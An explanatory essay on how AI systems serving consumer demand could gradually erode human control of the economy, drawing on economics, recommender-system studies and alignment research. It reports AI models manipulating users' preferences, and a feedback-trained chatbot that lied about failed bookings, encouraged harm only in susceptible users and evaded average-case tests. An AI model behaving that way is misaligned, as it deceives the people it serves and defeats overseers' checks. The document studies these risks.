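# How AI that serves consumer demand could take economic activity out of human control

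## How consumer demand steers an economy, and what losing control would mean

In a market economy, most decisions about what to produce depend, directly or indirectly, on what people buy. People also do most of the work, and their pay funds most of what they buy. Several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) argue that this arrangement could break down as machines take over the work, the management of firms and eventually much of the buying. They argue that this could happen without any machine seeking power or disobeying anyone. Companies and households would adopt each system because it did a job better or more cheaply than a person could, and people would gradually lose influence over the economy as a whole.

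Whether AI that serves consumer demand could plausibly take economic activity out of human control depends on how purchases direct production and in what sense people control an economy that nobody runs.

### From a cup of coffee to a hectare of land

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) uses coffee as its example of an economy that works for its customers. Anyone in a rich city can reliably buy a cup because farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas, most of them acting in their own interest, maintain a long chain of production and delivery.

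Suppose people in that city start drinking more coffee. Cafés run short and order extra, roasters compete for the available beans, and the price of beans rises. At the higher price, growers plant more and some drinkers switch to tea. If people start drinking less coffee instead, the price drops and the growers who were barely covering their costs plant something else. Growers can respond to the price without knowing why people changed their habits.

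The same process reaches goods that no consumer ever buys. The Soviet economist Leonid Kantorovich worked out how in 1939, and McAllester (2026), in *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, restates the result for an economy with no human workers at all. The model is a list of production processes, each of which turns some goods into others. The net output of good $i$ is

$$x_i = e_i + \sum_k (b_{ki} - a_{ki})\, z_k$$

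where $z_k$ is the speed at which process $k$ runs, $a_{ki}$ and $b_{ki}$ are the amounts of good $i$ that it uses and makes at unit speed, and $e_i$ is what nature supplies, such as land. Goods on sale to consumers have a market price, the one at which people buy exactly what is on offer. Goods that production uses up entirely, such as unroasted beans, have none. Kantorovich's theorem concerns plans that no small change could improve, counting improvement as more value to consumers at current prices. A plan is of that kind exactly when every in-between good can carry a "shadow price" such that each process in use breaks even and no idle process would make a profit.

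Consumers can change what a plantation grows without ever seeing it. Suppose roasted coffee sells for $12 a kilo and making a kilo takes only 1.2 kilos of unroasted beans. The beans are then worth $10 a kilo, and if a hectare yields 1,000 kilos a year, its use is worth $10,000 a year. Now suppose drinkers lose interest and the price of roasted coffee falls to $9. The beans are then worth $7.50 a kilo, and the use of the hectare $7,500 a year. If tea on the same land would bring in $8,000, growers switch land to tea until coffee is scarce enough to sell for $9.60, at which price the two crops pay equally.

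The theorem does not require human workers, so McAllester can treat an economy's responsiveness to purchases as a form of alignment with human values even under total automation. But the model is static and takes the buyers' money as given. It does not include the source of the $12, which for most people today is a job.

### Wants, needs and money

Consumer demand means what people are willing and able to pay for. Someone who wants a coffee but has no money adds nothing to it. Neither does a parent who can't afford a child's medicine, however urgent the need. Cigarettes are in high demand, although nobody needs them. A market responds to wants and needs only to the extent that they turn into demand.

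McAllester describes purchases as votes on what to produce, but acknowledges that rich people have more of these votes, while poor people's needs are more urgent and perhaps should count for more. McAllester sets this problem aside to do the mathematics, saying only that prices would reflect human values better if everyone had the same basic income.

Desmarais-Tremblay, in *W. H. Hutt and the Conceptualization of Consumers' Sovereignty*, traces the comparison between buying and voting to the American economist Frank Fetter, who wrote in 1905 that "the market is a democracy where every penny gives a right of vote". In a 1936 book, the British-born economist William Hutt gave the idea that buyers' choices ultimately decide what an economy produces its lasting name, consumer sovereignty. Hutt defined consumers as sovereign so long as they keep the power they exercise by demanding or refusing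 goods, and do not hand it to the state to use by command.

Hutt meant this as an ideal for judging economic systems, and his main concern was power. Persky (1993), in *Retrospectives*, notes that Hutt gave only passing attention to consumers' welfare or to market efficiency. That emphasis matters here because people could in principle lose their sovereignty while their welfare rose.

Penny votes are also a strange sort of democracy, because people with more money get more votes. Decades later Hutt, who attacked apartheid as unjust, proposed roughly the same rule for South African elections. He wanted to weight votes by income or by taxes paid, to counter the effect of enfranchising Black citizens. Few people would now accept that rule for an election.

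### Control without a controller

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) offers a definition of control that helps explain how people could lose control of something nobody runs, such as the coffee trade. It defines being in control as being able to set goals that are attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and then achieving them reliably. Whoever sets the goals need not be a single mind or sit at the top of a hierarchy. The paper gives the example of a research community, which settles on aims and keeps achieving them although its members never all meet and answer to no central office. Nobody has to write the goals down, since an observer can often infer them from what the group does.

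People control an economy when they can collectively set and change what it is for. They do this through their purchases, their votes and their choices about where to work. They don't have to plan production to have this control. If coffee drinkers gave up coffee, for example, the plantations would close. A ministry that fixed every production quota would be planning the economy, but the public would not control it if they could neither remove the ministers nor refuse the goods.

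The condition about foregone conclusions rules out some cases that might look like control. Chin and colleagues point out that humanity does not control the sunrise, however reliably the sun comes up. By the same reasoning, people do not control a system that gives them everything they need if it would have done so whatever they said. To tell whether they control it, one has to look at what happens when they change their minds.

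Some social theorists hold that outsiders can disturb a complex system but never command it, which would mean there was never any control to lose. Chin and colleagues reply that the dispute is largely about framing. They say that someone who shapes a system's conditions so that it reliably moves towards a desired result has control, even if it is imperfect, and that without the word we could not distinguish systems people can steer from those they cannot. This seems right, but it implies that control comes in degrees and always belongs to someone in particular. Shareholders might keep it while customers lose it. People can also lose control without any AI gaining it, if AI disrupts the means by which they used to get what they wanted.

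### The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*

Kulveit and colleagues published the fullest statement of the worry in January 2025. Gradual disempowerment is their term for the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state by many small steps, without a sudden AI takeover. They call a system "aligned" to the degree that it satisfies what humans want, and they build the case from six claims:

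1. Large systems such as economies and governments broadly produce what people want, but nothing in their nature guarantees it.
2. Two things keep them that way: deliberate human acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems' reliance on human labour and thought.
3. If that reliance shrinks, people lose influence of both kinds, and outcomes may drift away from what they want.
4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI may chase those rewards more effectively than people did.
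5. The systems affect one another, so misalignment spreads. A company can spend profits on lobbying and use the resulting law to make more profit.
6. Enough drift, especially if it happens everywhere together, would leave people unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

The argument depends mostly on the idea that an economy stays responsive to people because it relies on them. Explicit influence is what people do on purpose to change an economy's course, such as boycotting a company, going on strike, paying extra for goods that match their values, or refusing to work in an industry they think harmful. Implicit influence is what people have, even without intending it, because the economy needs their work and spending. A coffee company has to hire people who can quit and sell to people who can stop buying, so it takes some account of both,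 whether or not its owners care about them. Kulveit and colleagues believe implicit influence is the larger force, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen an economy without it.

"Gradual Disempowerment" is a little inconsistent about whether ordinary shopping is an explicit or implicit form of control. It lists consumer choice with voting as an explicit control, but later treats the preferences behind everyday purchases as implicit. It probably makes sense to separate the two by motive, so that joining a boycott counts as explicit control and buying a morning coffee out of habit counts as implicit.

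Automation could weaken people's power to influence the economy by refusing to work or buy. An industry that most people would be ashamed to work in could use capable AI to do the work. A strike has little force against an employer that can replace the strikers. Consumers have money mainly because they can do useful work, so if they lost their wages, they would buy much less unless they had another source of income.

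Kantorovich's theorem bears on that "unless" because, in theory, human purchases can steer an economy without workers perfectly well. The end of human work therefore does not by itself imply the end of human control. For that, either people's incomes must also shrink relative to the economy, or the connection between what people buy and what firms make must weaken in some other way. Kulveit and colleagues expect household purchasing power to decline unless there is redistribution on an unprecedented scale. But that is a separate claim, and someone could reject it while accepting everything they predict about automation.

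The nearest thing to evidence about what happens when reliance on people ends comes from governments. Kulveit and colleagues use rentier states as a precedent. These states live on oil revenue or similar income more than on taxes, so they can be less responsive to their citizens. The precedent is no more than suggestive, because such states still need human soldiers and officials, and a government that can ignore its taxpayers is only loosely like a firm that no longer needs human customers.

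### Relative and absolute disempowerment

The outcome could take two forms. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off, or grow richer, but direct a shrinking share of the economy. Suppose they direct 90 of 100 units of output today. If the economy grows tenfold while the amount they direct doubles, they will direct 180 of 1,000 units, and their share will have fallen from 90 per cent to 18. By then, dividends or a basic income might have replaced wages. The usual economic statistics would look very good, but Kulveit and colleagues suggest that almost all economic activity might eventually go to AI operations, such as vast computing infrastructure, that have nothing to do with human purposes.

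In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure even basic needs in an economy that is rich overall. The hectare of coffee land shows one way this could happen. If the operator of a solar farm for data centres offers $20,000 a year for it, beans have to sell for $20 a kilo, and roasted coffee for $24, before a grower can match the bid. Drinkers whose incomes have not doubled drink less. Losing some coffee is a nuisance, but the same change in wheat would cause a famine. Rich buyers already outbid poor ones in this way, but here the demand behind the winning bid would not come from people, even indirectly. Kulveit and colleagues add that suppliers might stop maintaining the infrastructure people depend on as human spending becomes a smaller share of the total, and that markets might become too fast and complicated for people to take part in.

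Relative disempowerment need not become absolute. A society could stay at 18 per cent indefinitely and live very comfortably. It would be in the weakest position when bidding for things that growth does not multiply, especially land, because its share of total spending would matter more there than how many other goods it could afford. Kulveit and colleagues accept that relative disempowerment might not lower anyone's quality of life, but they still consider it an enormous loss because humanity could no longer direct resources to the ends it chose. Readers who share Hutt's concern with power will see this as a catastrophe, though those who care only about welfare will not see much of one.

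### Earlier versions of the idea

In Philip K. Dick's story *Autofac* (1955), a network of automatic factories keeps supplying the survivors of a world war, who want it to stop so that they can run things themselves. When they smash a delivery, the truck unloads an identical one. They spit out the milk and report that it is "pizzled", a made-up word, and a machine comes to investigate. It tells them that the area needs milk, and that the network will shut down only when its production merely duplicates what is produced outside it. Nothing is produced outside it because the network holds all the equipment, and meanwhile it is using up the minerals.

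So the survivors get milk but have no say in what the factories produce. The factories meet a need as someone defined it years ago, and the survivors can't change that goal by refusing the goods. But Dick's network follows a fixed wartime plan, and nobody pays for anything. A market ought to be safer, because refusing to buy puts the seller out of business.

Scott Alexander took up the market case in 2016, in Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?*, a blog essay that its first lines label as speculation. It begins with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to improve the human race, the workers want to support their families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and at the far end of the chain a mother wants to drive her child to soccer practice. Then the company replaces the inventor with a design algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with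 software, each time for the sake of profit. An automated fund comes to own it. The batteries now go into trucks that haul raw materials for other automated firms. Each change made business sense, and by the end no human purpose is left anywhere in the company. (Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, later used the name "production web" for a network of automated companies that trade with one another and need no human input.)

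Alexander also raised the best objection to the scenario, which is that every chain of sales should end in a human customer and every chain of ownership in a human shareholder. The first companies had to sell to people, the next ones sold to those companies, and so on. A closed loop with no human customers is conceivable, but it would have to form by accident because nobody has a reason to finance one. In such a loop, one firm might turn steel into mining robots, another might use mining robots to produce steel, and each would take the other's product as payment.

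Alexander worried more about accidental slow distortion. If a hundred firms stand between a mine and a customer, and each is slightly out of line with what the next one needs, the first could end up very far from what anybody wants. For illustration, if each step preserved 99 per cent of the fit, a hundred steps would preserve about 37 per cent. That probably overstates the danger, because errors need not all point the same way, and a firm loses money if the next firm cannot use its product. This is the same correction that works in the coffee trade. But it is only as strong as the human spending at the end of the chain. Alexander saw this too, and wrote that non-human buyers would have power in proportion to the money they held. He did not expect any of this to happen, because he thought a superintelligent machine would emerge from a laboratory first.

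Two years later Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, sorted several dozen scenarios by how capable the AI is and by whose agency causes the harm. They placed the "ascending non-human economy" among the dangers of narrow AI, which is good at particular tasks but lacks general intelligence, and among harms that come from many agents interacting. In their view, measures that bind a whole society can prevent harms from such interactions, but rules for any single agent cannot. They gave the scenario only a few lines and no mechanism beyond "market forces". Kulveit and colleagues added an explanation of why economies have stayed tied to people so far, and hence of what might break that tie.

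### Is there enough alignment to lose?

The premise that economies broadly give people what they want is open to challenge. Human demand sustains a trafficking industry today, as Kulveit and colleagues mention, and monopoly and costs imposed on outsiders distort most real markets, including the coffee supply chain. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) distinguishes "human-detached" economic activity, such as zero-sum financial speculation, from "human-antagonistic" activity, such as addictive products and manipulative social media. People with urgent needs but no money can't turn those needs into market demand. Given these problems, it is fair to ask whether most of humanity ever had much control over the economy.

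Kulveit and colleagues answer in a footnote that some mechanisms now align these systems with human preferences to some degree, and that AI threatens those mechanisms. They do not claim that the systems satisfy human preferences completely or that they are just. The argument is logically valid, since someone with a small income can still lose it. Today's failures also support part of their case, because an economy that already pays firms to make addictive products will pay for AI that makes them better.

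The starting point still matters to the conclusion. If things are bad now, automation might improve them. An automated economy that gave everyone an equal basic income, as McAllester imagines, would respond to poor people's needs far more than the present one does. But people who cannot correct faults they have known about for decades may not do better with new ones.

Some people also have more to lose than others. A coffee picker casts very few of Fetter's penny votes, so most of her influence comes from the plantation's need for her labor. Automation would take that influence away, while a wealthy shareholder in the same plantation might hardly notice the change.

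The argument therefore requires only that dependence on people secures some benefit that would otherwise be missing. This is a weaker claim than "fairly aligned", and it is hard to doubt. Nobody knows how large the benefit is, and Kulveit and colleagues admit that there is often no outside reference point to measure it against.

The feared process happens in stages. First, firms build systems to measure what people want, but these systems may fail to capture it or may change it. Next, AI agents, which can search, negotiate and pay with little step-by-step instruction, begin to choose and buy for people. AI then takes over the running of companies, and automated buyers and sellers increasingly deal with one another. As machines replace human work, people lose the income and spending that gave them influence over the economy, unless income from owning the machines replaces what they lose. Finally,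 the arrangement becomes too hard to undo, which is called lock-in.

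## How systems built to satisfy wants can miss them or change them

A coffee grower can see from the price that people will pay for coffee, but not whether drinking it does them any good. Sellers have always counted sales, returns and repeat customers because they can't measure satisfaction directly, and those numbers are usually good enough for running a café. AI systems that serve consumers use similar numbers, but they can search through far more ways of raising them than a human manager could. Some of those ways leave people with less of what they want, and others change what they want.

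### Training on a stand-in

A proxy is a measurable stand-in, such as clicks or sales, for something harder to measure, such as whether a person is better off. Suppose a video service wants to show people videos they will be glad they watched. It has no record of whether people were glad, but it does record how long each person watched each video. Engineers train a model on those records to predict how long a person will watch a given video. The service shows each person the videos with the longest predicted viewing times, logs what they do, and retrains the model on the new data. Engineers also test changes to the ranking on a random sample of users and keep those that raise total viewing time.

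Viewing time is a sensible measure for a video service to start with, because people tend to watch good videos for longer. But a video can also hold attention with a cliffhanger, or with a question in the title that the presenter takes twenty minutes to answer. When the service selects only mildly for viewing time, most of the top-scoring videos score well because they are good. The harder it selects, the more it picks videos that also hold attention in these other ways. Once the videos are about as good as they can be, nearly all further gains in viewing time have to come from such methods.

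Some invented numbers show how the link can break. Let $x$, from 0 to 10, be the effort that goes into grabbing attention, $E$ the engagement that the service measures, and $V$ the true value to the viewer, which it can't measure:

$$E = 10 + 2x \qquad\qquad V = 10x - x^2$$

A little effort helps viewers by giving them clear titles and tight editing. Raising $x$ from 2 to 5 increases engagement from 14 to 20 and value from 16 to 25. Raising $x$ further to 10 increases engagement to 30 but reduces value to 0.

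Suppose the company had once surveyed its viewers at 2 and 5. It would have found 1.5 points of extra value for every extra point of engagement, and might reasonably have decided to maximise engagement. By that rule, an engagement of 30 should bring a value of 40. The company would have had some warning if it had surveyed viewers at every step in between, since value rises by 5 points, then 3, then 1. But it had chosen engagement to avoid surveys, which are slow and expensive.

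Real products may not follow this curve, and with a different one, more effort might always benefit viewers. Still, a proxy that works well today may fail once a more powerful system pursues it.

### Christiano's slow failure

*What failure looks like* (2019), an essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, is the best-known account of where this could lead. Its first part contrasts convincing a voter, Bob, to vote for Alice with helping him work out whether he should. A campaign can convince Bob by trial and error because it soon finds out which messages work, but trial and error won't show whether electing Alice would help bring about the society he hopes for. Reducing reported crime differs from preventing crime in much the same way.

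Machine learning is very good at trial and error, so Christiano expects it to widen the gap between what people can measure and what they care about. Companies, police forces and legislatures would hand more decisions to systems that pursue measurable goals. One such goal is profit, which stands in for the value a company delivers to its customers. Christiano predicts that the pursuit of profit will eventually consist mostly of manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. When shareholders tried to do some good with their money, their advisers would fool them into believing it had worked.

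People would notice some of these problems and fix them by improving the measures or banning the worst practices. But as the systems grew more complicated, fixing the problems would itself require automated trial and error aimed at some other measurable goal. Christiano expects no clear moment at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer for a while. *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020) adds that reported security and life satisfaction would look excellent, since the systems would be pursuing those figures. If the story is right, most people would experience this path into relative disempowerment as prosperity. Christiano did not think it was the most likely future. In the comments below the essay, he said he expected people to solve enough of the alignment problem to avoid catastrophe, and offered the story as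 a description of what failure would look like if they didn't.

History gives some reason for doubt. For much of the history of computing, people have tried each new method on everything, noticed where it gave silly answers, and stopped using it there. In the late 1940s, for example, the American mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex method, which finds the best solution to a large class of planning problems, and he later tried it on his own diet. The computer's first menu included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next menu called for 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts he gave up and ate sensibly. People also still value love and justice, which can't be counted, even though computers made it easier to work with things that can.

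The usual reply is that Dantzig reviewed the computer's diet before following it, whereas a system that acts by itself can do harm before anyone reviews its plans. Its mistakes may also be harder to spot than the 500 gallons of vinegar in Dantzig's diet. Christiano's story is also set at a time when AI runs a very large part of the economy, which has no precedent.

Institutions have also kept using bad measures for years. Clarke's example is CompStat, which American police departments use to track crime and decide on promotions. It encouraged officers to leave crimes unrecorded. In New York, reported crime fell by 80 per cent at one point, while officers said in interviews that the true fall was around 40 per cent. These figures are rough, because Clarke took them from a podcast. Clarke thinks the pressure on officers may have left cities less safe than they would otherwise have been. But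 a 40 per cent fall is still a large improvement, so the figures support the optimistic view nearly as well as the pessimistic one.

Investigators eventually caught the tampering, partly because they could question the people who did it. Clarke doubts that anyone could question machine learning systems in the same way. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, replied that a single such system is easier to inspect than a single human brain, so the answer depends largely on whether AI replaces individual workers or whole institutions. In a comment on Christiano's essay, Carl Shulman thought a long, comfortable drift was unlikely, because people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo things like click-driven manipulation. He expected the problems either to be fixed or to get much worse.

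The historical record is reassuring about failures that people notice quickly, but much less so about slow ones that never show up in collected data. Social media may already have caused some of these slow failures.

### The host who keeps refilling the bowl

A host who sees that a party guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is silently hoping that someone will take it away. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses this scene to introduce a model of an online platform that tries to make its users happy but can only see what they do.

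Each user in the model has an impulsive side and a considered side, and the considered side's preferences count as what the user really wants. A session consists of a stream of items, such as videos. An item is worth $\bar v$ on average to the considered side while its interest lasts, and after each item there is a probability $q$ that it still wants more. Time spent on any item costs $W$, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. With probability $p$ an item also appeals to the impulsive side, and then the user goes straight on to the next one without thinking about whether to stop. If the user visits the platform at all, the expected number of items $T$ and the expected net benefit $S$ are

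$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\qquad S = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The first term in each covers the items the user wanted. The second covers the extra items consumed on impulse, which lengthen the session and only waste the user's time.

Take $W = 1$, $\bar v = 2$ and $q = 0.8$, so that the user wants five items on average and gains 1 from each. As the platform makes its content more "moreish", which is Kleinberg and colleagues' word for a high $p$, this happens:

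| Probability of an impulse to continue ($p$) | Items consumed | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 (five in six) | 10 | 0 |
| Higher | 0 | 0 (the user stays away) |

The platform could also have reached ten items by offering content that keeps people interested for longer. With $q = 0.9$ and no impulses, sessions again last ten items on average, but the benefit is 10 instead of 0. The platform can't tell the two cases apart by session length, whereas a restaurant knows what is in its food.

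Impulsive appeal isn't always bad in this model. If moreish items are also a bit more enjoyable, raising their appeal at first increases both benefit and engagement, then increases engagement while reducing benefit, as in the worked example. Suppose each item's value is $2 + 0.8p$ instead of 2. The user's benefit peaks at 6 when $p = 0.5$ and a session lasts six items. A platform that maximises engagement will keep raising $p$ until sessions last between 13 and 14 items and the benefit has fallen to zero.

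At that point the user quits, as one would expect in a market. This correction comes late and without warning, because engagement climbs steadily until it drops to nothing. It does limit the harm, though, because the user's considered side decides whether to visit at all. A platform may provide none of the benefit it could have, but it won't leave users worse off than if it had never existed.

### What Twitter's ranking selected

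The best test of the gap between engagement and wants on an actual platform is *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023). In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users of Twitter, now called X. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also gathered the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all of these tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from, and rated how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

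The comparison with recent tweets matters because people choose whom to follow, so someone who follows angry accounts is partly responsible for an angry feed. Even so, the ranking picked tweets that expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (based on how much ratings varied within the recent tweets). Among political tweets, the gap was 0.75. The tweets it picked were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 each, and left readers feeling worse about that side, by 0.17.

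Overall, users said they wanted the tweets in Twitter's ranked feed slightly more than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they wanted the ranked ones less, by 0.18 standard deviations. Internal tests at Twitter had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the platform, so time spent was a poor guide to what users said they wanted, at least for political content.

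What people say they want is also a proxy, and using it instead didn't solve everything. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's tweets by what that person had asked to see, the feed showed more happiness and less anger, largely because the re-ranking removed tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed at about the same level.

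The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the audit covers one moment on one platform, nearly four years ago. It shows what the ranking selected, but not its long-term effects on people.

### Paying for a world without the product

Kleinberg and colleagues' floor depends on users being able to leave without losing anything. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues tested whether this holds for TikTok and Instagram in an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025) and a policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (2026), describe the experiment.

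The researchers asked students how much money they would need to turn off an app for four weeks. To give the answers real consequences, they later drew an amount at random and offered it to students whose answers implied they would accept. On average, users wanted $55 to give up TikTok and $47 to give up Instagram. By the ordinary standards of economics, then, both apps are worth a good deal to their users.

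The researchers next asked what students would pay, or need to receive, if every participant at their university, including themselves, turned the app off together. On average, users would pay $24 for this to happen with TikTok and $6 with Instagram. With non-users included, the averages rose to $43 and $9. Among students who kept using an app they would rather see switched off, the most common main reason was fear of missing out, given by 76 per cent of Instagram users and 40 per cent of TikTok users. Only 5 per cent of students wished Maps, an app with no social side included for comparison, did not exist.

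In such a market, each new user makes life a little worse for those who stay out, until staying out is worse than joining. People then join something they would prefer did not exist. Their use of it is rational and need not involve impulse or addiction.

Some of the results are not fully consistent. Sixty per cent of TikTok users put a negative value on it in the money questions, but only 33 per cent said they would prefer a world without it. Among Instagram users, 46 per cent put a negative value on it and 57 per cent said they would prefer a world without it. Part of the mismatch may arise because the money questions concerned four weeks without the app on one campus, rather than a world without it. College students are also unusually exposed to what their classmates are doing. The results are more reliable on whether the average value is positive or negative than on how large it is.

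This is a problem for consumer sovereignty. Each of these students can refuse a product, which is the power Hutt cared about, but none of them can buy a campus without TikTok, so what many of them want most never becomes demand. An AI system that gave every student exactly what that student chose would keep them all on the app.

### Where wants come from

The discussion so far has treated people's wants as fixed. In *The Affluent Society* (1958), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that in rich countries production increasingly creates the wants it satisfies, which he called the dependence effect. This happens partly because people want what their neighbours have and partly because firms advertise. Hungry people want food without being persuaded by advertising. But if a firm first has to create the desire for its product, Galbraith argued, that desire can't justify making the product.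 He concluded that rich societies overrated private goods and neglected public ones.

Friedrich Hayek replied in 1961 that the conclusion doesn't follow. He argued that very few wants are innate, perhaps only those for food, shelter and sex, and that people learn the rest from one another. Nobody would want novels if nobody had ever written one, but that doesn't make literature unimportant. A want learned from others is still a person's own. Hayek accepted that producers as a group influence tastes, but argued that no single producer can determine what a particular consumer wants, because each is only one of many competing influences.

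Hayek was right that a want's origin doesn't settle its worth. His point about single producers, however, is about how much power sellers have. When he made it, advertisers sent the same message to millions of people and could not hear them answer, whereas an AI system can talk to one person every day, remember the conversations and adjust what it says. If a single system did most of a person's searching and recommending, that person would also encounter fewer competing influences.

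Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, sides with Galbraith and argues that AI already strengthens firms' influence over wants through targeted advertising. In a thought experiment that takes this trend to its limit, companies that make people want to consume more and work harder outgrow the rest, until people are addicted to both and earn only enough to survive and keep working. The scenario assumes nearly unlimited technology and almost no political constraint on markets, so it is a warning about where the trend could lead, not a forecast. It does raise a possibility that Hayek's reply leaves aside, that competition between firms could favour those best at shaping wants.

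### Why it can pay to change the customer

An AI system need not have any designer who wishes to manipulate people. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show how the incentive can arise from adding up rewards over time. They write $\theta$ for a person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. At each step $t$ the system takes an action $a_t$ in a situation $s_t$, and the person judges the result according to a reward function $R_\theta$. The action can alter the person's state of mind as well as the situation. A recommender system that maximises clicks over $H$ steps is then doing roughly this:

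$$\text{maximise} \quad R_{\theta_0}(s_0, a_0, s_1) + R_{\theta_1}(s_1, a_1, s_2) + \dots + R_{\theta_{H-1}}(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}, s_H)$$

The problem arises because the index on $\theta$ changes from one term to the next. Each step is scored by how much the person values it at that step, so the system can raise its total either by giving people what they like or by making them easier to please.

In Carroll and colleagues' example, a man dislikes conspiracy theories, and showing him one scores −100. But it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on every further dose scores +100. If leaving him alone scores nothing, a system that converts him earns

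$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100(H-2)$$

The policy breaks even over two steps and gains over any longer period, earning 800 over ten steps. The system needs no concept of a mind to arrive at this policy. It only has to find, by trial and error, that one sequence of recommendations scores better than another.

Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases with two possible states of mind and a change that is certain and permanent. If the average reward attainable after the change is higher than the best attainable without it, a system that looks far enough ahead will always make the change, because it gives up reward only once to change the person and gains more at every later step.

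Stopping the system from looking far ahead works in the conspiracy example, but it doesn't prevent some kinds of influence that bring immediate results. Clickbait raises clicks today and destroys trust later, so a system will use it unless it looks far enough ahead to account for the lost trust. Carroll and colleagues note that this was one reason YouTube explored longer time horizons.

Another remedy is to judge everything by the preferences people had at the start. But this would hold people to views they might have outgrown, and could lead to outcomes they hate. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet but would be miserable as one. A system that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find a fault in each. The most cautious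 one allows a system to influence a person only if every version of that person, before and after, would be at least as well off by their own standards. In the conspiracy example, no action meets that condition.

The same numbers can also describe influence that seems welcome. Someone who hates the first month of piano lessons and loves all the later ones has the same pattern of rewards as the man with the conspiracy theories. Hayek's point about learned wants applies here too, since the mathematics can show that a system has an incentive to change someone but not whether the change is bad. Judging that requires looking at how the system did it and whether the person would have agreed had they understood what was happening.

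The theory is much more certain than the claim that any of this has already happened to users of recommender systems. Clarke quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who holds that systems built to maximise clicks make people's political views more extreme because extreme people are more predictable. Milli and colleagues review the evidence, and most of it doesn't support a claim that strong. People who watched extreme channels on YouTube often got there through subscriptions and links from other sites. Experiments on Facebook and Instagram lasting up to three months found no significant effect of the ranking on hostility between political camps. But a ranking that rewards angry posts may also lead people to write more of them, and the experiments could not detect that effect because everyone sees those posts.

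### Language models trained on approval

A chatbot's maker can record users' approval directly, through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what training on such feedback might do. They took a small language model that had already had safety training and trained it further on ratings from users simulated by other language models. They repeated the cycle of conversation, rating and retraining several times.

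Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In one setting, people tempted by drugs or violence gave a chatbot therapist higher ratings when it encouraged them, so after training it did encourage them. In another, users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool always failed. Users gave poor ratings when told about the error, so the trained model often claimed that the booking had gone through. At other times it tried to talk them out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

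Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only 2 per cent of users reward harmful encouragement. The model still learned to give it, but only to those users, whom it identified from hints in their descriptions. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original, so a company that checked average behaviour would have missed the problem.

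Mixing safety examples into the training data had little effect, even when they made up three quarters of it. Having a second model veto harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In the booking case, this stopped the model from lying, but the model then more often steered people away from booking, which is harder to detect.

Williams and colleagues simulated the users in these experiments and assumed their gullibility. They also used small models from 2024. More importantly, the models mostly learned to please or deceive people whose wants stayed the same. The setting that came closest to changing wants involved users who were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The trained model made them much more likely to do it by leaving out the drawbacks, but Williams and colleagues admit that this setting was unrealistic. When they rewarded the model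 over conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable and harm did not increase significantly. The experiments are therefore good evidence that approval is a proxy that can be corrupted, but they provide little evidence about the slow reshaping of people that Carroll and colleagues' theorem describes.

### How far AI can move people

Experiments suggest that AI is highly persuasive when it argues openly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with ordinary people, elite competitive debaters and 19 professional canvassers from a British firm. The typical canvasser had held about 10,000 such conversations. The canvassers shifted people's attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and the AI shifted them by 5.9 points more. The AI was also roughly three times as effective at raising real donations to charity.

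Much of the AI's success seems to have come from information. The people it talked to rated it higher than the canvassers for explaining the issue and showing what a donation would achieve. They also rated it higher on emotional appeal and every other technique the researchers asked about. Hayek would presumably not have objected to someone giving money after learning what it would buy. An equally persuasive AI could argue for a worse cause, but people in these conversations could at least see the argument and reject it.

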